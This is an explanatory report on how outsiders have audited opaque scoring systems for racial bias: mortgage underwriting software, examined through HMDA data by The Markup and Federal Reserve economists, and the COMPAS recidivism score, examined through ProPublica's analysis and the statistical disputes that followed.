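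The mortgage industry calls approval software automated underwriting. A lender enters the application, and the software estimates the risk of default, checks whether the loan meets the rules of its loan program, and recommends whether to approve it. Fannie Mae's version, Desktop Underwriter, considers factors such as late payments, savings, debts relative to income, and the size of the down payment. It is not allowed to use race or a stand-in for race, such as the neighborhood. Fannie Mae publishes the list of factors but not the formula that combines them.

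The lender still makes the decision. After the program approves an applicant, the lender's staff may still reject the application because they cannot verify the applicant's income, because an appraiser values the house too low, or because the lender has a stricter rule of its own, which the industry calls an overlay. They may also approve someone the program turned down, for example if the applicant has a good explanation for a missed payment.

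The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 expanded what lenders had to report under HMDA. Since 2018, most lenders have reported each applicant's credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value), along with the software's recommendation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the two ratios but withholds the credit score and the recommendation, saying they could reveal too much about identifiable borrowers.

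Several trade groups, including the American Bankers Association and the Mortgage Bankers Association, had opposed even collecting the new data, citing the risk of a cyberattack. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wrote to the bureau in 2014 that publishing the recommendations could allow outsiders to reverse-engineer their programs. Withholding the recommendations from the public version of the records that lenders must file by law protects, among other things, the two companies' proprietary formulas.

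### The Markup tests the public file

Emmanuel Martinez analyzed HMDA data in 2018 for Reveal, a nonprofit newsroom, and found racial gaps in denials in 61 metropolitan areas. Lenders replied that he lacked three essential variables: the debt-to-income ratio, the loan-to-value ratio and the credit score. When the first two became public, he repeated the analysis for The Markup. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, which The Markup published with its stories in August 2021, describes his method.

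The 2019 file had more than 17 million records. Martinez kept only applications for conventional loans from people buying a home to live in, and only those that ended in a loan or a denial. He dropped withdrawn applications because their meaning is unclear, though researchers told him that some lenders stall until unwanted applicants give up. That left 2,433,071 applications.

Martinez then ran a logistic regression with 17 variables, including the applicant's race, income, loan amount, the two newly public ratios, the type of lender and the racial makeup of the neighborhood. He also knew which underwriting program a lender had used, but not what the program had recommended.

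Compared with white applicants, the figure was 1.8 for Black applicants, 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants. For Black applicants, it was 1.7 in Atlanta and 2.5 in Chicago. Martinez ran the model separately for 959 local areas, but most had too few applications or gave a poor fit. Of the 128 with usable results, 89 had a figure of at least 1.5 for one or more groups. Minneapolis was the only one where all four groups fared worse than white applicants. Minnesota's attorney general later warned lenders not to be surprised by an investigation, according to The Markup's *Legislators, Regulators Call for Additional Scrutiny of Mortgage-Lending Industry* (2021).

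The main story claimed more than these results supported. It described applicants of color as looking "almost exactly the same on paper" as the white applicants, although Martinez had never seen anyone's credit score. Its headline referred to a secret bias in mortgage-approval algorithms, but he had measured the lenders' final decisions, which come after the software's recommendation. The Markup's editor, Julia Angwin, acknowledged this limit that week in *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021). A biased program, a biased loan officer or a difference in credit scores could each have produced the same gap.

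### From odds to percentages

The Markup reported that lenders were 80 percent more likely to deny Black applicants, but this figure comes from an odds ratio of 1.8, which compares odds rather than probabilities. Martinez also gives his cutoff for a large local disparity both as "at least 50 percent more likely" and as an odds ratio of 1.5.

His figure for debt confirms it. He wrote that applicants whose debt payments took half or more of their income were nearly 46 times as likely to be denied as applicants with low debts. Since no denial rate can exceed 100 percent, a true ratio of 46 would mean lenders denied fewer than 2.2 percent of low-debt applicants. That is implausible, because lenders approved only about 90 percent of white applicants and 80 percent of Black applicants in that group.

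Converting the odds ratio into a percentage requires a starting rate. In the Federal Reserve economists' data, lenders denied 8 percent of white applicants. The calculation then goes as follows:

- The odds of denial for a white applicant are 8 to 92, or 0.087.
- Multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 0.157 for a similar Black applicant.
- Odds of 0.157 correspond to a probability of 0.157 ÷ 1.157, or about 13.5 percent.

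The gap in denial rates is 5.5 percentage points, and the Black applicant is 1.7 times as likely to be denied. With the same odds ratio, the gap would be 3.7 points if the starting denial rate were 5 percent and 11 points if it were 20 percent.

Even 5.5 points may overstate the average gap, because the calculation treats every applicant as having the same 8 percent risk. If 95 of every 100 white applicants instead had a 5 percent risk of denial and the other five, deep in debt, had a 65 percent risk, the average would still be 8 percent. An odds ratio of 1.8 would raise the two risks to 8.7 and 77 percent, for an average of 12.1 percent, about 4 points higher. Heavy debt had such a strong effect in Martinez's model that the real distribution of risk was probably uneven too.

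### The lenders' objections

The Markup sent its method to four trade groups before publication. None found a mistake in the calculations, but all four criticized the analysis for leaving out credit scores and histories. The Mortgage Bankers Association's *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending* adds that regulators do not treat gaps in HMDA data alone as proof of unfair lending, because their examinations use much more information about each borrower.

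Martinez's own article includes figures that suggest why the omission mattered. In the CFPB's analysis of the 2019 data, Black applicants for the most common type of conventional loan had a median credit score of 724, about 35 points below the white median. Lenders cited credit history in 33 percent of their denials of Black applicants, compared with 21 percent for white applicants. If a model leaves out credit scores, some of the effect of this difference will appear as an effect of race.

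The Markup replied that it could not use credit scores, which the government withheld partly because the industry had lobbied for secrecy. It also pointed out that the bureau, which does have the scores, had found higher denial rates for people of color even among applicants with the same score. That finding was a good answer to the claim that credit scores explained the whole gap, but it did not show how much of the gap they explained. A figure of 1.8 can lead readers to assume that they explain little.

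The trade groups also objected to the exclusion of government-backed loans, which suit borrowers with low credit scores. The Markup answered that researchers at the Federal Reserve and the CFPB also analyze conventional loans separately, because the loans have different terms and approval standards. Including government-backed loans would not have erased the raw difference, since about 65 percent of Black applicants for FHA loans got one, compared with about 75 percent of white applicants.

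Individual lenders had data that could have answered the question for their own decisions. Martinez had named seven lenders with especially wide gaps. One of them, Fairway Independent Mortgage, replied that its own analysis controlled for credit and found no significant difference by race. Movement Mortgage said its analysis did not show that it was twice as likely to deny Black and Latino applicants, but gave no specifics. Outsiders could not check either lender's reply.

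The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, made the stronger counterclaim that HMDA data show no systemic discrimination after adjusting for risk, according to a summary of the AEI Housing Center's *Exploring alternative explanations for appraisal under-valuation*. The center's critique of The Markup used borrowers' later defaults as its test, so it faces the problem Browne and Tootell described in Boston.

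### The confidential file

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending* (2024), Federal Reserve System economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo used the confidential HMDA records for 2018 and 2019, which contain the variables that the public file lacks. The Journal of Finance published the final version in 2025, with the same main conclusion.

Their sample had 8,975,213 applications for 30-year, fixed-rate loans that lenders had run through one of the three main underwriting programs. Lenders denied 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants. If they had always followed the software, they would have denied 14 percent and 5 percent. The economists estimated the gap in lenders' decisions while holding more and more factors constant.

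| Factors held constant | Black-white gap in denials |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1 points |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 points |
| The recommendation, credit score, both ratios, income, loan amount, county, month, lender and whether there was a co-applicant | 2.0 points |

More than three-quarters of the gap disappeared. The economists call the remaining 2 points "excess denials". The equivalent figures were 1.4 points for Asian applicants and 0.9 for Hispanic applicants.

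The software's recommendation accounted for only about half of the gap because lenders departed from it in 15 percent of Black applicants' cases and 8 percent of white applicants' cases. Some of these departures came from overlays, which are extra requirements that a lender applies to everyone. But among applicants with similar finances, lenders were more likely to reject minority applicants whom the software had approved and to accept white applicants whom it had turned down.

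Bhutta and colleagues compare their 2-point gap with the 8 points that the Boston Fed found, and conclude that lenders now comply much better with the fair lending laws. Comparing percentage points can mislead here, because lenders in Boston in 1990 rejected more applicants overall. The Boston gap, 28 percent against 20, is an odds ratio of about 1.6. Adding 2 points to the white denial rate of 8 percent gives a ratio of about 1.3, while subtracting 2 points from the Black denial rate of 18 percent gives about 1.15. The gap therefore also shrank when measured in odds, but less dramatically than the fall from 8 points to 2 suggests.

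| | Munnell and colleagues | Martinez | Bhutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 3,000 in Boston, 1990 | 2.4 million in the US, 2019 | 9.0 million in the US, 2018–19 |
| Loans | Conventional, purchase | Conventional, purchase | Conventional and government-backed, purchase and refinancing |
| Credit information | Credit history, supplied by lenders | None | Credit score and software's recommendation |
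| Compared with white applicants | Black and Hispanic applicants together | Black applicants | Black applicants |
| Gap after controls | 8 points | About 4 to 5.5 points | 2 points |
| Approximate odds ratio | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.15 to 1.3 |

The Markup and the Federal Reserve study used different samples, so the difference between their results does not directly measure how much credit scores explain. Bhutta and colleagues included refinancing and government-backed loans, and left out very large loans and the roughly one application in ten that did not go through the main programs. They found excess denials of roughly similar size across loan types and purposes, so the choice of loans probably does not account for most of the difference. Their model also included the software's recommendation and a separate adjustment for each lender. Isolating the effect of credit scores would require rerunning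 Martinez's model on his own 2.4 million applications with the scores added, which only someone with the confidential file could do.

The lenders were right that the withheld information explained much of the gap, though some of them had argued against collecting it. In October 2022 the American Bankers Association's magazine, *ABA Banking Journal*, reported on an earlier version of the study under the headline "Fed study finds 'limited role' for racial bias in mortgage lending."

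### Race-blind software as a measuring tool

The 2 excess points could come from disparate treatment or from other omitted variables. Bhutta and colleagues used the software to check for such variables. The software cannot use race, so if it turns down one group of applicants more often than another that looks identical in the HMDA data, the difference must come from something in the application that is not in HMDA, such as the applicant's savings.

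With the observable factors held constant, the software was 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend Black applicants for approval than white applicants. The difference grew as credit scores fell, and lenders' excess denials were also highest among applicants with low scores. The 1.5 points can't be subtracted from the 2-point estimate of lenders' excess denials, because that estimate already takes the software's recommendation into account. The result shows only that Black applicants tended to look riskier in ways that the economists could not see. The software showed almost no such difference for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so this part of the argument does not explain their excess denials.

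The next step was to ask whether lenders' rules about those unseen factors could produce excess denials. Suppose a lender requires all applicants to have six months of mortgage payments in savings, and Black applicants are less likely to have that much. The lender will reject a larger share of them, and a researcher without data on savings will see a racial gap that the available data can't explain. If such rules cause the gap, strict lenders should have larger gaps than lenient ones.

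Bhutta and colleagues measured strictness at the 100 largest lenders by comparing how often each rejected white applicants with how often other lenders rejected similar white applicants. Using only white applicants kept any mistreatment of minority applicants out of the measure. Stricter lenders had larger gaps, and the correlation between strictness and the gap for Black applicants was 0.63. Excess denials were 3.8 percentage points at the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 at the most lenient third. The strict lenders did not seem to attract riskier applicants, since the software rated their applicants about the same as other lenders' applicants.

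The correlation could also reflect discrimination. Staff make more of the decisions at lenders that often reject people whom the software has approved, and Browne and Tootell had found that this kind of judgment left room for discrimination. Evidence on repayment, however, favors the economists' reading. Among 48 lenders of government-backed loans, the strict ones had fewer borrowers who fell seriously behind, even after adjusting for credit scores, debts and down payments, so their extra requirements seem to have screened out some real risk. The economists claim only that unseen factors explain part of the 2 points, and their evidence supports that.

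They also looked for discrimination where it seemed most likely, and found no clear sign of it. Excess denials were no higher in counties where a few lenders dominated the market. Excess denials of Black applicants were about twice as high at online lenders, where borrowers never meet a loan officer. If face-to-face prejudice were the cause, one would expect the opposite. Lenders also did not seem more likely to discourage minority borrowers from applying, but that test used people who already had a mortgage, so it could not detect discouragement of first-time buyers.

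In surveys of recent borrowers, Black borrowers were more likely than similar white borrowers to have their closing delayed, and far more likely to have to redo paperwork because of delays. Lenders often attributed excess denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. If a loan officer follows up on a missing document for one applicant but not another, the second applicant's denial will look justified in the data, even though the unequal help was itself disparate treatment.

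One approval in The Markup's investigation depended on this kind of help. CBS News' *How biased mortgage lending keeps people of color locked out* reports that a lender turned down Crystal Marie McDaniels, who is Black, because she was a contractor, two days before she was due to sign for a house in Charlotte, North Carolina. Her white co-workers were also contractors and had mortgages. The lender approved the loan after her employer vouched for her in several emails, and denied that race had played any part. In HMDA data, her application would appear as an ordinary approval.

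### Why disparate impact is missing

Bhutta and colleagues tested only for disparate treatment and explicitly excluded disparate impact. This required them to hold constant the credit score and the software's recommendation. Factors whose fairness they took for granted accounted for about 7 points of the original 9.1-point gap. A researcher measuring disparate impact would have to ask whether lenders should rely on the score and the recommendation at all.

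In 2021 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still required a credit-scoring model, Classic FICO, built on data from the 1990s. It did not count on-time rent or phone payments, but it lowered the scores of people whose unpaid bills went to debt collectors. According to The Markup, payday lenders, which tend to open branches in neighborhoods of color, report only missed payments. An applicant who had paid rent on time for ten years might therefore have a low score, and a study that controls for the score would not detect the harm.

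Race-blind software that relies on such factors can still have a disparate impact. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, reviews their programs every quarter for compliance with fair lending laws. The US housing department told The Markup that it had asked the companies to change some criteria after such reviews, but would not say which. Fannie Mae began counting on-time rent payments in September 2021. It had announced this a few weeks after The Markup started asking about its algorithms, and would not say what prompted the change.

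The lenders' overlays raise a similar question about business justification. A rule that reduces defaults has one. But the government bears most of the loss when a government-backed loan fails, and Bhutta and colleagues doubt that overlays on these loans are always justified. Settling this would require the software's formula, each lender's own rules and repayment records linked to individual applicants. The HMDA data, even in their confidential form, include none of these.

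### Rules and records in 2026

The CFPB's April 2026 rule ending disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is relevant to the part of the gap that the Federal Reserve economists set aside. Before the rule, a lender accused over its overlays could defend them as a business necessity. Under the CFPB's reading of the act, the lender no longer needs a defense if it applies the overlays to everyone alike. The rule does not amend the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages.

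The bureau has also narrowed its plan to collect the small-business lending data that the Dodd-Frank Act called for. Under a final rule published on May 1, 2026, only lenders that make at least 1,000 such loans a year must report, up from 100, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. The rule excludes businesses with revenue above $1 million; the old limit was $5 million. It also drops data on pricing and on the reasons for denials. Collection starts on January 1, 2028, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Issues Final Section 1071 Rule* (2026). Auditors who want to repeat the mortgage studies on small-business loans will have to wait until then, and they will still lack the denial reasons that HMDA provides.

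The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 lets regulators penalize banks that neglect low-income areas. In July 2026, two regulators also proposed easing its requirements for smaller banks and monitoring which groups receive community development grants, according to Williams (2026) in *Trump admin revamp of anti-redlining law targets activist groups*.

HMDA itself has changed less. In December 2025 the CFPB gave notice that it wanted to keep collecting the data and invited comments until February 9, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *CFPB Seeks Input on Continuing Mortgage Data from Lenders* (2025). To adjust for inflation, it also raised the asset threshold for exempting banks from $58 million to $59 million for 2026. Under a 2018 law, lenders that make fewer than 500 mortgages a year can leave out some of the newer fields, including credit scores. The bureau still collects the scores and the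 software's recommendations from larger lenders, but neither the notice nor the new threshold would add them to the public file.

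## COMPAS: risk scores obtained from a Florida sheriff

The public mortgage file omits the approval software's recommendations, so Martinez could study only lenders' decisions. In Broward County, Florida, however, the sheriff used a commercial product called COMPAS to score people after their arrest. Florida's open-records law covered the sheriff's files, including the scores, even though a private company had designed COMPAS.

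In 2016 ProPublica used those files to show that COMPAS made different mistakes about Black and white defendants. The company replied that its scores predicted new arrests about equally well for both groups. Both statements were true. Computer scientists and statisticians soon proved that when one group has a higher rate of rearrest, an imperfect score can't both predict equally well for the two groups and make the same mistakes about them at the same rates.

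### A private score in public files

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, a prison manager, founded its maker, Northpointe, in 1989, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). The company now trades as equivant. The software uses questionnaire answers, some from the defendant and some from official records, to produce several scores from 1 to 10. One predicts any new offense within two years, and another predicts a violent one. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

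ProPublica's main article, *Machine Bias*, put the number of COMPAS questions at 137. Northpointe gave the reporters the basics of its formula, including that it considers education and employment, but kept the calculations secret. The company, since renamed equivant, later objected to the figure of 137. According to its *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the questions measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk score.

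Julia Angwin, who led the ProPublica team and later edited The Markup, recalls in The Markup's *Investigations and Tools* that the work took two years. The team had little earlier research to draw on. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh had reviewed 19 risk tools in 2013 and found that most had been examined in only one or two American studies, often by the tool's own developers. Desmarais told the reporters that she could not find any substantial set of American studies of racial bias in the scores.

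ProPublica chose Broward because it is a large county that used COMPAS before trial, and because Florida has a strong public records law. The sheriff's office provided the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial, since the county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release and whom to hold.

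### Matching scores to arrests

To check whether the scores' predictions came true, ProPublica downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state. It then matched people across these files, as Jaspin had done with bus drivers, by first name, last name and date of birth. Researchers at Florida State University had used the same method in a 2010 study of COMPAS in the same county.

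A misspelled name or wrong birth date can hide a person's later arrest or attach someone else's arrest to that person. The reporters checked a random sample of 400 cases and found wrong matches in 15, or 3.75 percent, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

They defined reoffending as a new offense that led to a jail booking within two years of the score, the period Northpointe's own guide uses. They left out traffic tickets, some violations of local ordinances, and arrests for missing a court date. To match each score to the case that prompted it, they looked for an arrest or charge within 30 days of the assessment, and dropped anyone for whom they found none. The main comparison covered 7,214 people.

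### Who got the wrong label

ProPublica combined medium and high scores into one "higher risk" group because, according to Northpointe's guide, both attract more attention from supervising agencies than low scores do. It then counted how many people in each group were arrested again.

| Black defendants | Low score | Medium or high score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
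| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| Total | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 |

| White defendants | Low score | Medium or high score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| New arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |
| Total | 1,600 | 854 | 2,454 |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had labeled higher risk. The top row of each table gives a rate of 45 percent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had labeled low risk. The second row gives a rate of 28 percent for Black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 48 percent for white defendants (461 of 966).

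Reading down the columns gives a very different impression. Of the 2,174 Black defendants labeled higher-risk, 1,369 were arrested again, so the label was right 63 percent of the time. For white defendants, the label was right in 505 of 854 cases, or 59 percent.

Bad matches can't account for the gap in false positives. At the sample's error rate, about 139 of the 3,696 Black defendants would have been matched to the wrong record. If all of those errors had produced false positives, removing them would lower the false positive rate from 45 percent to 40 percent. However, the reporters did not publish separate matching error rates for each race.

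The violence score had a similar gap, with false positive rates of 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants. It was also far less accurate. Only 20 percent of the people it labeled higher risk had a new arrest for a violent crime.

### How 0.477 becomes 45 percent

The tables do not adjust for age or criminal record, so ProPublica also ran a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. The model estimated the odds of a medium or high score from a person's race, sex, age band, number of prior offenses and type of charge, and from whether the person had a new arrest in the following two years. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477. The article reported this as "45 percent more likely", which takes four steps:

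- A coefficient in a logistic regression is the logarithm of an odds ratio. Raising *e* to the power 0.477 gives an odds ratio of 1.61.
- The model's constant, −1.526, describes its baseline defendant, a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offenses, a felony charge and no new arrest. His odds of a higher score are *e* to the power −1.526, or 0.217, which is a probability of 17.9 percent.
- Multiplying 0.217 by 1.61 gives odds of 0.350 for a Black man who is otherwise the same, or a probability of 25.9 percent.
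- Dividing 25.9 by 17.9 gives 1.45.

This avoids the mistake The Markup later made with its mortgage odds ratios. But the 45 percent figure applies only to the baseline defendant. For a man with five prior offenses and a new arrest, the same model gives a 62 percent chance of a higher score if he is white and 73 percent if he is Black, which makes the Black man 17 percent more likely to get one.

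Critics found it odd to explain a score by something that happened after it. The reporters wanted to know whether Black defendants scored higher than their later arrests would justify, which is a reasonable question. But a yes-or-no record of rearrest only partly measures a person's risk. If Black defendants had a higher average risk of arrest, some of that difference would still appear in the coefficient for race, even if the score measured risk correctly.

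### The company's defense

In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It mainly argues that the reporters neglected the base rate, the share of each group that is later arrested again. It prefers to measure how often a label turns out to be wrong. A judge who sees a higher-risk label doesn't know what the defendant will do, and wants to know what share of people with that label are arrested again. By that test, the figures of 63 and 59 percent are close, and the small difference counts against the claim that COMPAS exaggerated the risk of Black defendants.

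Independent researchers confirmed the company's calculation. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp used ProPublica's data to compare rearrest rates at each risk level. Among low-risk defendants, 29 percent of white people and 35 percent of Black people were rearrested. The figures were 53 and 56 percent at medium risk, and 73 and 75 percent at high risk. Adding race to a person's score, age and sex did not significantly improve the prediction. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2016) found that Black and white defendants reoffended at roughly equal rates at each of the ten scores.

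Flores and colleagues also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones, but their own tables show a higher false positive rate for Black defendants either way. When medium scores counted as higher risk, the rates were 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. When only high scores counted, the rates were 14 and 5 percent, a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio.

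They also objected that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, and that pretrial tools should predict different things, such as whether a defendant will turn up in court. This criticism applies more to Broward County than to the reporters, because the county was using the scores on defendants awaiting trial, and an audit of a deployed system has to test it on the people it is used on.

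ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* wrongly claims that white defendants with higher scores are more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. By its own figures, 59 percent of the white defendants with higher scores had a new arrest, compared with 63 percent of the Black defendants. The claim is based on likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher score raises the odds of a new arrest. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, but white defendants started from lower odds, 0.65 compared with 1.06. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives odds of about 1.45 for white defendants with higher scores, which is still lower than the 1.71 for Black defendants.

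### Why a score can't pass both tests

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' figures are tied together. Start with the people who have a new arrest. The score catches some of them, and the false negative rate fixes how many. The share of higher-risk labels that prove right then fixes how many wrong labels accompany the right ones. Dividing the wrong labels by the number of people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

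FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of higher-risk labels that prove right, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The Broward numbers fit:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | 51% | 39% |
| p / (1 − p) | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| (1 − PPV) / PPV | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 |
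| Product: false positive rate | 45% | 23% |

If, in both groups, 61 percent of COMPAS's higher-risk labels had proved right and 37 percent of future arrests had been missed, the difference in base rates alone would have produced false positive rates of 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. That gap is 16 points, compared with 21 points in the real data.

A more accurate score would narrow the gap. If a score were far more accurate than COMPAS, with 90 percent of its higher-risk labels proving right and only 10 percent of future arrests missed, the same base rates would give false positive rates of 10 and 6 percent.

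Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three conditions for scores that state a probability. First, among people given a 60 percent risk, 60 percent of each group should reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Second, people who do not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups. Third, people who do reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. The proof does not depend on how the score is produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as to software.

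The theorem doesn't settle which kind of equality matters more. Chouldechova worked out the consequences of some alternatives. If a new score kept the accuracy of higher-risk labels at the white level, 59 percent, and lowered the Black false positive rate to the white one, it would have to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who go on to have a new arrest, up from 28 percent. Another option, setting a different cutoff for each race, would be disparate treatment, because a score of 5, for example, could count as higher risk for a white defendant and low risk for a Black one.

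She also showed how unadjusted scores could affect sentencing, using a hypothetical rule that adds ten months to the sentence of anyone with a higher-risk label. Among people who would not have been arrested again, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.1 months more than white defendants, which is ten months multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Among people who would have been arrested again, the difference would be about two months. A score that is equally predictive for both groups can therefore still burden one of them more, and the harm depends on how courts use it. If a high score led to a place in a treatment program instead of a longer sentence, the same errors would have quite different effects.

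### The 998 people who should not have counted

ProPublica put its data and code online, and researchers used them in many papers on algorithmic fairness. Nobody seems to have noticed a serious mistake in the main file for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the dates when people were scored. Barenstein was an economist at the Federal Trade Commission but did the work independently of the agency.

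The arrest records ended around April 1, 2016, so the reporters could follow someone for two full years only if the sheriff had scored that person by April 1, 2014. They correctly dropped people scored after that date who had no new arrest, but they kept 998 who had been rearrested. As a result, everyone in the file who was scored in the last months of 2014 had been rearrested. The published data gave a two-year rearrest rate of 45.1 percent, which falls to 36.2 percent when those 998 people are removed.

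| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Higher-risk labels that proved right | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Low-risk labels that proved right | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

Correcting the mistake doesn't change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and the mistake added none of those. The false negative rates barely change, because the extra people had about the same mix of scores as other people with a new arrest. The central finding of the 2016 article still holds. The two measures also still conflict, because the base rates still differ by 13 points.

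The corrected data somewhat weakens the company's defense. The gap between the groups in how often a higher-risk label is correct grows from 4 percentage points to 6, and across all defendants, 48 percent of those labels are wrong. Northpointe had used the flawed data in its rebuttal without catching the error, as had Flores and colleagues.

Recent accounts still rely on the figures from 2016. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the original error rates and concludes that both sides were right, which still holds after the correction. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* says that COMPAS predicted correctly 61 percent of the time and calls this similar to Northpointe's claim of 68 percent, but the two figures measure different things. The 61 percent is the share of higher-risk labels that proved right, which falls to 52 percent after the correction. The 68 percent is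 the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. ProPublica's own figure for that chance was about 64 percent.

Barenstein also listed smaller faults. The reporters left 756 people out of the two-year file for no stated reason. They also calculated everyone's age as of April 2016 instead of the assessment date, which overstated ages by more than a year.

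### Guessing at the formula

Scores and arrest records show how often COMPAS was wrong, but not why it gave anyone a particular score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work backward from the scores to the formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners defines the violence score as a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and employment, and history of noncompliance. Race is not one of the terms. The weights are secret, and three of the terms are subscales that combine several questionnaire answers in ways the guide does not explain.

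Rudin and her colleagues added probation records to the public data, but could still reconstruct only 15 of the 40 questionnaire items behind the two recidivism scores. They had none of the answers about education, employment or drug use. To isolate the effect of age, they used the guide's equation, in which only the two age terms can lower a score. Someone with no record before the current arrest should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If the equation is right, plotting everyone's score against age should leave a straight line along the bottom edge of the graph. The plotted scores left a curved edge instead. For the general score, each extra year of age lowered the raw score by about 0.056 up to age 33, and by only 0.021 after age 50.

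Rudin and colleagues argued that ProPublica's regression had assumed a straight-line effect of age, and that because age and race are correlated in the data, this error could show up as an effect of race. The published regression actually used three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The objection still has force, because the model treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age.

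After subtracting their estimated age effect from each COMPAS score, Rudin and her colleagues tried to predict the remainder with and without knowing the person's race. Race improved the predictions very little, so they concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about age, because none of their models predicted the remainder well, and a small but consistent difference between two groups may hardly change a model's average error. They acknowledged that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their guesses.

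They also showed that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by the reporters' definition. Since such a simple formula can produce an error-rate gap, finding a gap in a secret formula's scores does not reveal what the formula contains.

Northpointe answered that the equation in its guide was an informal description. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) took this as a sign that the three researchers had been right about age, and pointed out that the flaws in the reporters' analysis had come to light only because their data and code were public. The company also said that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and logic. Defendants lack that access, but if agencies hold the formula, a records request might obtain it unless a trade-secret exemption applied. In some welfare fraud cases,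 reporters later obtained the model itself.

Secrecy also makes individual mistakes hard to correct. Rudin and colleagues found people with long or violent records and the lowest possible score, possibly because someone entered the wrong information. They also describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score, because he did not know how much that answer counted. They later estimated that the violence score uses up to 26 answers. If staff got 1 percent of answers wrong, about 23 percent of those scores would be based on at least one wrong answer.

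In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) quotes at length, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the secrecy of the formula and allowed judges to use COMPAS at sentencing if the report includes certain warnings. These must state that the company has not disclosed how it weighs the factors, that no study has yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. Judges who read the warnings still have no way to adjust the scores for these problems.

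Institutions that use COMPAS can test it on their own records. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* examines four years of past scores at a New Mexico jail, where the tool had last been validated in 2020.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

Every figure in this dispute measures new crimes by new arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people counted as "false positives" in Broward probably did commit another crime but were not arrested for it. Other defendants may have been arrested for something they did not do. People who moved and offended in another state may be missing from the records.

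If police caught offenders of every race equally often, using arrests to measure reoffending would mostly blur the results. If they did not, it could create an apparent difference where none exists. In an invented example, half of Black defendants and half of white defendants commit another crime, but police arrest 80 percent of the Black offenders and 60 percent of the white ones. The data will show base rates of 40 and 30 percent, even though the two groups reoffend at the same rate. A score that predicts arrests accurately will rate Black defendants as riskier, and it will pass the company's test because its higher-risk labels will prove right equally often for both groups. An outside auditor with the same arrest records could not discover the problem either.

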